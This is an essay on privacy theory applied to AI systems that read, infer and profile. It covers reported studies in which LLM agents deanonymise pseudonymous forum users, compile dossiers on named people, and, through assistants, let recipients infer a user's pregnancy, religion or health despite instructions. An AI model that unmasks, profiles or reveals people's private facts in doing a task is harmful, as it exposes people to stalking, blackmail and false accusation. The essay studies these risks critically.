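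Control accounts support different answers. Menges could agree with Posner, unless the computer counts as someone the information reaches. But an agency that searches everyone's email for suspects seems to take away people's negative control, even though it will learn nothing about most of them.

Müller offers a more direct reply:

1. A machine that analyses people's data either understands the data or doesn't.
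2. If it does, it breaches their privacy.
3. If it doesn't, a person has to complete the analysis, and this breaches their privacy.
4. So the analysis breaches their privacy either way.

When Müller wrote, he could say that almost everyone agreed that computers didn't understand anything, so his argument depended on the third step. His evidence for that step was an American list of suspected terrorists, which contained more than 200,000 people in 2006. Nearly all of them must have been innocent, so officials would have had to check the names. But this shows only that officials end up reading about the people the computer picks out, not that anyone breaches the privacy of the millions it passes over. Müller himself concludes that data-mining breaches privacy "as soon as a person is involved", so he accepts more of Posner's principle than he seems to.

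### A million conversations, none of them read

Google relied on a similar principle when it introduced Gmail. Schneier reports that Google defended matching advertisements to people's messages by saying that only computers read them. Chatbots make the question more pressing, because people tell them a great deal and a program has to read every message to answer it.

Suppose a company wants to know what people use its chatbot for. A program reads a million conversations, summarises each, sorts the summaries into groups, and shows staff only the groups and their sizes. An employee learns that 4,000 people asked how to leave a violent partner, but not who they were. No person reads a conversation to complete the analysis, so Müller's third step fails, and on an access account of privacy, those 4,000 people have lost none.

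Totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose the chatbot company's staff see on Monday that 41 people at a certain firm have asked about bankruptcy. On Tuesday, Anna joins the firm and the total rises to 42. If nobody else changed the total, the staff can infer that Anna asked. The chatbot company can make this harder by withholding totals for small groups and reporting only approximate numbers.

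Even perfectly anonymous totals can reveal a general fact that someone could use against a person outside the data. If the totals show that 95 of every 100 people who ask a certain series of questions have diabetes, an employee who hears a cousin ask the same questions over dinner can infer that she probably has it, though she may never have used the chatbot. The company's anonymity protects only the people counted in the totals. Whether the company should also worry about the cousin depends on who is right about whether statistical inference can violate privacy.

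Chatbot users seem to care who reads their conversations, since they would apparently pay much more to keep out human reviewers than to keep their chats out of a model's training data. This might partly support Posner's view, but users would also pay something to avoid the training. On Nissenbaum's theory, users could reasonably object to the company's analysis even if they were happy for a program to read their messages, because they sent the messages to get an answer, not to take part in market research.

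### A reader that understands, remembers and acts

Posner's claim was about sifting, but a program could do much more with what it reads. Suppose an insurer's program reads a woman's messages, infers that she has a heart condition, and raises her premium. No employee sees the messages or the diagnosis. On an access account, she has lost no privacy, although the program has used her information against her as a nosy clerk would have. The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* argues that programs can know things in the sense that matters here, because they use information to serve companies and governments at other people's expense.

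This case is awkward for Posner in particular. If people want privacy only as a means, as he assumes, the woman should mind the program as much as she minds the clerk, since the consequences for her are the same. Posner may think that the insurer is entitled to the facts, but that reason for allowing the program doesn't depend on whether it is sentient. Someone who accepts premise 1, and so cares only about misuse, should worry more about machine readers than an access theorist does.

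A program's ability to understand what it reads matters for privacy even if the program isn't conscious. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues that a smarter eavesdropper can judge more of what it hears and pass on more, though its intelligence doesn't determine whether the eavesdropping is an invasion. If a man writes to his sister about his doubts, a program that can follow the letter may flag him, while one that searches for the word "bomb" will miss him. More people therefore have reason to be careful about what they write when the program can understand it.

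David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has defended machine reading by arguing that computers don't break the rules. According to the Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill*, his point is that computers don't get curious and can't be bribed or blackmailed. *Automate and chill* replies that European data protection law doesn't distinguish between access by machines and access by people. Omand's point is also weaker for an assistant that remembers what people tell it and follows written instructions than for a simple filter. If a couple share such an assistant and the husband asks it about divorce lawyers, it may reveal this to his wife while helping her plan their anniversary.

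People may also react to a machine as if it were a person. Calo's *People Can Be So Fake* describes experiments in which people disclosed less and presented themselves more favorably when a computer interface included a virtual person, even when the experimenters explained that no human would see the answers. The women who confided in chatbots about their health had the opposite experience, so a human manner can evidently make people either more or less guarded. In both cases, people may have been responding to the impression that someone was there rather than to any judgment the machine made about them.

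Whether they were mistaken depends on whether a machine can have an opinion of them. The man who practises dancing behind his blinds doesn't mind if his cat is in the kitchen, because the cat has no opinion of his dancing. If a household robot had opinions, he might want it to leave the room, even if it never told anyone what it had seen.

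## AI systems that can infer private facts about anyone

Unlike a household robot, which can only watch the people it lives with, a language model can infer private facts about a stranger from a few of her online comments. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on her commute and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. She never mentions her age, sex or city, but a model can infer that she is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

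This is attribute inference, working out an undisclosed fact about a person from other information. Research on how well language models do this began with *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues. A good detective could have placed the woman in Melbourne too. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues observe in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that the models don't necessarily find anything a skilled investigator would miss. They mainly make finding it much cheaper.

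### Putting names to accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people who write under pseudonyms. To avoid exposing anyone who was hiding, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised what each user had posted, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, so about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

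Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about how they use AI, which were partly redacted to give them some anonymity. Of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine, though the team could only check these matches by hand.

In another test, the program tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When it was set so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, it found 45 per cent of the people. An older method, which researchers first used to match people's film ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

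The Hacker News users were easy to identify because they had never tried to hide, as CyberScoop also notes in its report on the study. People who write less are much harder to identify. In a test on Reddit, Lermen and colleagues split each user's posts about films into two profiles and used the program to match them. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3 per cent of users whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48 per cent of those whose profiles had ten or more in common.

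The figure of nine in ten is also easy to misread, because all 338 users had a LinkedIn page for the agent to find. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 anonymous writers can be identified from what they have left elsewhere online, and that the agent performs as it did in the test, naming the wrong person about 7.4 per cent of the time. It would correctly name 67 of the 100, misname about 7, and put a wrong name to about 67 of the other 900. Fewer than half of its names would be right, and about 74 people would be credited with or blamed for something they hadn't written.

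### A dossier for a hundred dollars

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from their name, using only sources that anyone can query online. It found evidence of an affair that one volunteer thought he had hidden well, and a home address that another believed was not online. It linked a third volunteer to her father, although neither had ever mentioned the relationship publicly.

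Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian report on the study, that the agent wrote about 140 dossiers on consenting participants, 89 of whom read theirs in full and rated it. The average dossier ran to 12,800 words and cost about $100. Participants rated the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy, and their median estimate of how long a person would have needed to do the same work was 30 hours.

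Paleka and colleagues also hired three professional investigators to answer the same 88 questions as the agent about the families, relationships and whereabouts of seven volunteers. The investigators got 55 per cent right, taking about four hours per volunteer at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and got 78 per cent right with a budget of $70.

The investigators might have done better in their ordinary work, where they can telephone people or knock on doors. The estimate of 30 hours is also a guess by people who had probably never investigated anyone. If that estimate is roughly right, an investigator at $72 an hour would have charged $2,160 for a dossier the agent produced for $100.

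About 97 per cent of the participants found at least one mistake in their dossiers, but when the researchers checked 20 dossiers closely, only about 3 per cent of the claims were false. The two figures are compatible because the dossiers were long. If each claim had an independent 3 per cent chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims would have a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one error, since 1 − 0.97¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.97.

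Some of the agent's mistakes were funny, such as identifying a family cat with its own Facebook page as a volunteer's sister, but others were serious. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the agent wrongly accused one participant of exaggerating his achievements, which he said could end someone's career. Readers are unlikely to doubt a false claim in a dossier when they have just confirmed twenty true ones.

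We can't tell from the study how the agent would do with someone who has hardly any presence online. All the participants had agreed to be investigated, and people with something serious to hide probably didn't volunteer. But staying offline may protect people less than they expect, because their relatives and employers post things too. Lying may not help much either. 爱范儿 describes a test in which one volunteer planted false details about himself, including an invented girlfriend. The agent concluded that he was trying to confuse anyone who looked him up.

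Chen and colleagues report that their agent, starting from little more than a name and an employer, compiles a profile in ten minutes for less than $3, with over 90 per cent of the facts correct. That is cheaper than Paleka's dossiers, but the two may differ a great deal in depth, so the prices aren't directly comparable.

### What an assistant gives away by being helpful

An AI assistant that manages someone's email can reveal facts about her without anyone investigating her. Suppose a woman with diabetes asks her assistant to book a hotel for a work trip. The assistant never mentions diabetes, but it asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, so the coordinator can guess that she has it.

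In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They invented ten people and gave the assistants background records about each, such as hobbies and purchases. They then added records that revealed one sensitive fact, such as a pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. Each assistant answered routine messages about hotels, flights and meals that it could handle properly without the sensitive records. Another model read only the reply and made at most three guesses about the sender. To allow for lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the guessing model named the same fact when the assistant had not seen the sensitive records.

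The table shows the results when the assistants had instructions not to overshare sensitive information.

| Model | Stated the fact outright | Let the reader infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Without those instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol stated the fact in 10.3 per cent of cases and let the reader infer it in 40.8 per cent. The instructions therefore helped, and hardly affected how well the assistants did their tasks. But the assistants were much better at avoiding the word "diabetes" than at noticing what else would reveal it. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason made little difference to this.

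These figures probably overstate how often a private fact leaks in a single exchange. Huang and colleagues sampled five replies to each message and counted a leak if any of the five revealed the fact. The model reading the replies was also told to look for private facts, whereas most hotel clerks are only trying to answer the question about the fridge. However, a travel company could run a similar model over every booking it receives. The assistant could often avoid the problem by asking whether the room has a fridge without saying why.

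### Public facts that nobody used to join together

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, distinguish inferring a hidden attribute from gathering scattered facts that are already available. Paleka's agent did both. Practical obscurity used to protect people, because the facts about them took too much effort to find and put together. Gathering removes that protection, though it may seem more innocent than inference because every fact is already public.

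The US Supreme Court relied on practical obscurity in 1989, when it refused journalists access to the FBI's record of a man's arrests and convictions. Anyone could have found the same events by searching the files of enough courthouses, but the court thought a single summary should be treated differently. Paleka and colleagues mention a similar case from 2014, in which the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to remove a link to a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts. The newspaper could keep the notice on its own website, where few people would find it without a search engine.

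The price of a search greatly affects how many people will look someone up. Suppose 1,000 people are at least slightly curious about a man. His estranged brother would pay $2,000 to know everything about him, 20 others would pay $100, and 600 would pay $3. At an investigator's prices, perhaps nobody looks him up. At $100, 21 people do, and at $3, 621 do. Hundreds of people now know all about a man who was practically unknown, although no source has become less secret and nobody has broken into anything.

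An access account of privacy implies that a person loses no privacy until somebody actually looks. That is true, but it understates the change, because AI makes it much more likely that somebody will look. Lundgren's suggestion that people can have a right against substantial *risks* of access fits the case better. Nissenbaum's theory also fits better, because the people who published each fact expected only a few readers to see it, mostly for the reason they published it.

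Someone who thinks privacy matters only because of possible misuse can also explain why practical obscurity was valuable. Most of the 600 are harmless, but a few may not be. Paleka and colleagues write that the average person "was never worth the effort of an investigation". The effort required protected people from blackmailers as well as busybodies.

### Who writes the blog?

Suppose a family doctor called Clare writes an anonymous blog about her depression. Sam, who has been depressed himself, has found it a great help. He asks his AI assistant who writes it because he wants to send her flowers. He would never hurt her or tell anyone. By comparing the blog with a medical register and the results of local running races, the assistant could work out that the writer is Clare.

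Clare might object if the assistant worked out her name, kept it on file or told Sam. The table shows what each account implies about these three acts.

| | Working it out | Keeping it | Telling Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow instrumental view | Fine, if nobody misuses the result | Wrong if it creates a real risk of misuse | Fine if Sam is certainly harmless, but the assistant can't tell |
| Dignity and respect | Disrespectful, because her anonymity shows that she objects | Disrespectful if it is kept for later use against her wishes | Overrides her wish a second time |
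| Control account | Disputed, since she published the clues herself | Lets a company decide who finds out | Takes away her choice about who knows |
| Republican view | Shows that the company has power over her | Makes that power easier to use | Gives Sam power over her too |
| Contextual integrity | Joins facts from settings with different norms | Puts her name in a setting she never entered | Breaks the condition on which she published |

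Even on the narrow view, Sam's good intentions don't settle the matter, because the assistant has only his word for them. Suppose 1,000 people with equally innocent stories ask assistants to identify bloggers like Clare, and ten of them are stalkers. If each honest reader would gain 1 unit of well-being from learning the name and each stalker would do 500 units of damage, answering everyone would bring 990 units of benefit and 5,000 of harm. So someone who cares only about misuse should want the assistant to refuse, although Sam himself is harmless. The narrow view would allow the assistant to tell Sam if it could be certain about him.

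Someone who cares about dignity will care less that Sam is harmless. Clare chose to write anonymously, and Sam knows it. He is like the student behind the pianist's curtain. A colleague who happened to recognise Clare's phrasing would have done nothing wrong, but Sam is asking the assistant to search for her identity. It is less clear that the assistant disrespects Clare, since it may not be capable of respecting anyone, but the people who decide what it does are certainly capable of respect.

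Control theorists may disagree about the first step. Mainz's Inference Principle allows the assistant to infer anything from a blog and a register that it reads legitimately. Rumbold and Wilson would reply that Clare gave up her right only over what she meant to make public. Whoever is right, she plainly has an interest in deciding whether Sam knows. Marmor could explain this interest by pointing out that she presents herself as a patient on the blog and as a doctor at work, and wants to keep the two roles separate.

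Republicans object mainly to one-sided power, so they might ask the company to delete Clare's name at once. Deletion would once have been a good remedy, and forgetting would have been enough with the town clerk. But if the assistant can work out her name again tomorrow for $4, deleting it leaves the company with almost as much power as before. A republican would therefore want some outside limit on whom the company may identify, rather than rely on the company choosing to refuse.

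Contextual integrity is the most flexible of these accounts. Chen and colleagues use it to analyse profiling by strangers, which they say breaches the transmission principle because people publish information for a limited purpose and the profiler uses it for another. The medical register exists so that patients can check that their doctor is qualified, and the race results exist so that runners can see how they did. But if Clare wrote one night that she was about to kill herself, telling an ambulance service where she lives would serve health care, so both the recipient and the reason for sharing the information would be different.

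The assistant can still suggest that Sam leave a comment on the blog, and help him write it. Clare would then get her thanks and could decide for herself whether to tell him who she is.

### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that make these assistants have published rules that bear on Sam's request. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs them not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. This rule is sensible because a fact can be findable and still private. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is less definite. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh against one another.

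These rules mostly cover a model's output to the user. They would probably stop an assistant from naming Clare, but they are less clear about whether it may infer her name while producing some other answer. Huang and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can follow such a rule exactly and still let the reader infer the secret.

Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic extended how long it keeps consumers' conversations from 30 days to five years, unless they opt out of having their data used for training. If the assistant did tell Sam, Clare's name would be in that conversation, but only Sam could opt out, because Clare isn't a customer. The problem is worse if an assistant is designed to remember the people its user knows. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse Is Building Dossiers on Your Friends and Family* (2026) says that Meta's assistant reportedly keeps detailed profiles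 of users' contacts, including people who have never used it.

Models sometimes decline to identify people. When Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on the 33 scientists, it refused or gave no answer in 22 cases. But an assistant that refused every request for information about a person would be very annoying, since people have good reasons to look up a plumber or a new business partner. 爱范儿 reports that 42 per cent of participants in Paleka's study thought assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14 per cent thought they should usually help. It adds that the researchers want developers to test models for this kind of misuse before release, as they do for hacking.

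### What the law covers

Chen and colleagues are not quite fair when they complain that European and Californian privacy law still depends on explicit identifiers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers anyone who can be identified indirectly, and whether someone can be identified depends partly on how much time and money it would take. So when the cost of identifying a blogger falls to $4, data that a company could once treat as anonymous may become personal data, even though the data hasn't changed. Californian law counts the inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone as personal information, but it exempts much publicly available information.

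The EU also has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice decided that these rules can apply to facts that reveal something sensitive only by inference. The case came from Lithuania, where officials had to declare their partners' names for publication online, and a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, linking Clare's name to the blog would create sensitive data about her health. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so Sam may not break any rule by asking. But this exemption doesn't cover the company that answers him.

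The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds some bans, which have applied since February 2025. It prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, or to infer things like their politics or sexual orientation from biometric data such as their faces. It also bans building facial-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. These bans target particular methods, which is odd from Clare's point of view. An employer who used a camera to judge whether she looked depressed would break the law, but the ban on inferring emotions concerns biometric data, so it wouldn't cover a program that reached the same conclusion from her blog posts.

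In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should count as personal for an organisation only if that organisation could reasonably identify the person. This could loosen the rules for companies that hold supposedly anonymous data, but cheap AI agents could cancel out much of the effect, because almost any organisation can now use one to try to identify people.

In the United States, the main disputes are about government surveillance. Courts have sometimes accepted what Paleka and colleagues call the mosaic theory. Under this theory, tracking someone for a long time can be a search under the Fourth Amendment even if anyone could have seen each movement. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But federal agencies have bought location data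 from commercial brokers without a warrant. The House voted in 2024 to restrict this, but the bill did not become law.

Buying data in bulk was less worrying when nobody had time to go through it. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes AI agents as a growing threat to the privacy of location data, and Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95 per cent of people in a set of phone records. The issue became a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and browsing, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in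 illegal surveillance and wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, which doesn't address Amodei's concern about surveillance that is legal.

British law gives the intelligence agencies similar freedom. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that they probably use AI to map people's relationships and predict their movements from public and private data, and that Parliament continues to exempt them from many rules that bind everyone else. Republicans should find this more troubling than anything Sam does, because Clare could at least find out about Sam and complain.

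### What cheap inference is good for

Such inference can be harmless. Suppose a man mentions to his assistant over several weeks that he is thirsty, tired and up all night. If the assistant suggests a test for diabetes, it has inferred a private medical fact from scattered remarks, as a profiler would. But it has told only him, and he will probably be grateful. He has little reason to complain under any of the accounts, unless the assistant keeps its guess and shares it with an insurer. Chen and colleagues propose that people use their agent to find out what strangers could learn about them, though a company offering this service would have to make sure that its customers were asking about themselves.

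Medical research benefits too, because patterns in large sets of records can show which drugs have dangerous side effects. Researchers usually want to know about thousands of patients and don't care who any of them are, so cheap identification is mostly a problem for them. The scientists who spoke to Anthropic's interviewer presumably relied on the redactions, and the next group may be less frank. Lermen and colleagues point out that withholding data is often the only effective way to protect structured records, but that withholding online text would harm online communities, which are valuable because of what people write there.

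The best argument for identifying people against their will is that some of them should be held to account. Suppose a different anonymous blog praises an antidepressant, and its author is the marketing director of the company that makes the drug. His readers have a good claim to know who he is, because he is deceiving them about something that affects their health. Posner's complaint that people use privacy to mislead others applies much better to him than to Clare. GIJN's *How to Track Down People Who Don’t Want to Be Found*, a guide for investigative journalists, explains how to build a profile of such people, and few would want journalists to stop doing so.

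However, accountability doesn't depend on cheap inference as much as this suggests. A reporter would already have spent 30 hours investigating a drug company that secretly runs a blog, but not investigating Clare. When the price of an investigation falls from $2,160 to $100, most of the people who become worth investigating are ordinary, because the powerful already were. But a local newspaper with two reporters might never have looked into a corrupt councillor at the old price, and a tenant might now discover who really owns his building.

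Face recognition shows how hard it is to allow useful searches while preventing harmful ones. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the American company Clearview has been testing a tool that starts from a face match and finds the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts. Such a tool could help the police find a kidnapper who appeared on one security camera, but it could also give them the names and addresses of everyone at a demonstration. The software would work the same way in both cases. The difference lies in who is asking and why, and a company can check that far more easily when a police force has a warrant than when a customer says he wants to send flowers.
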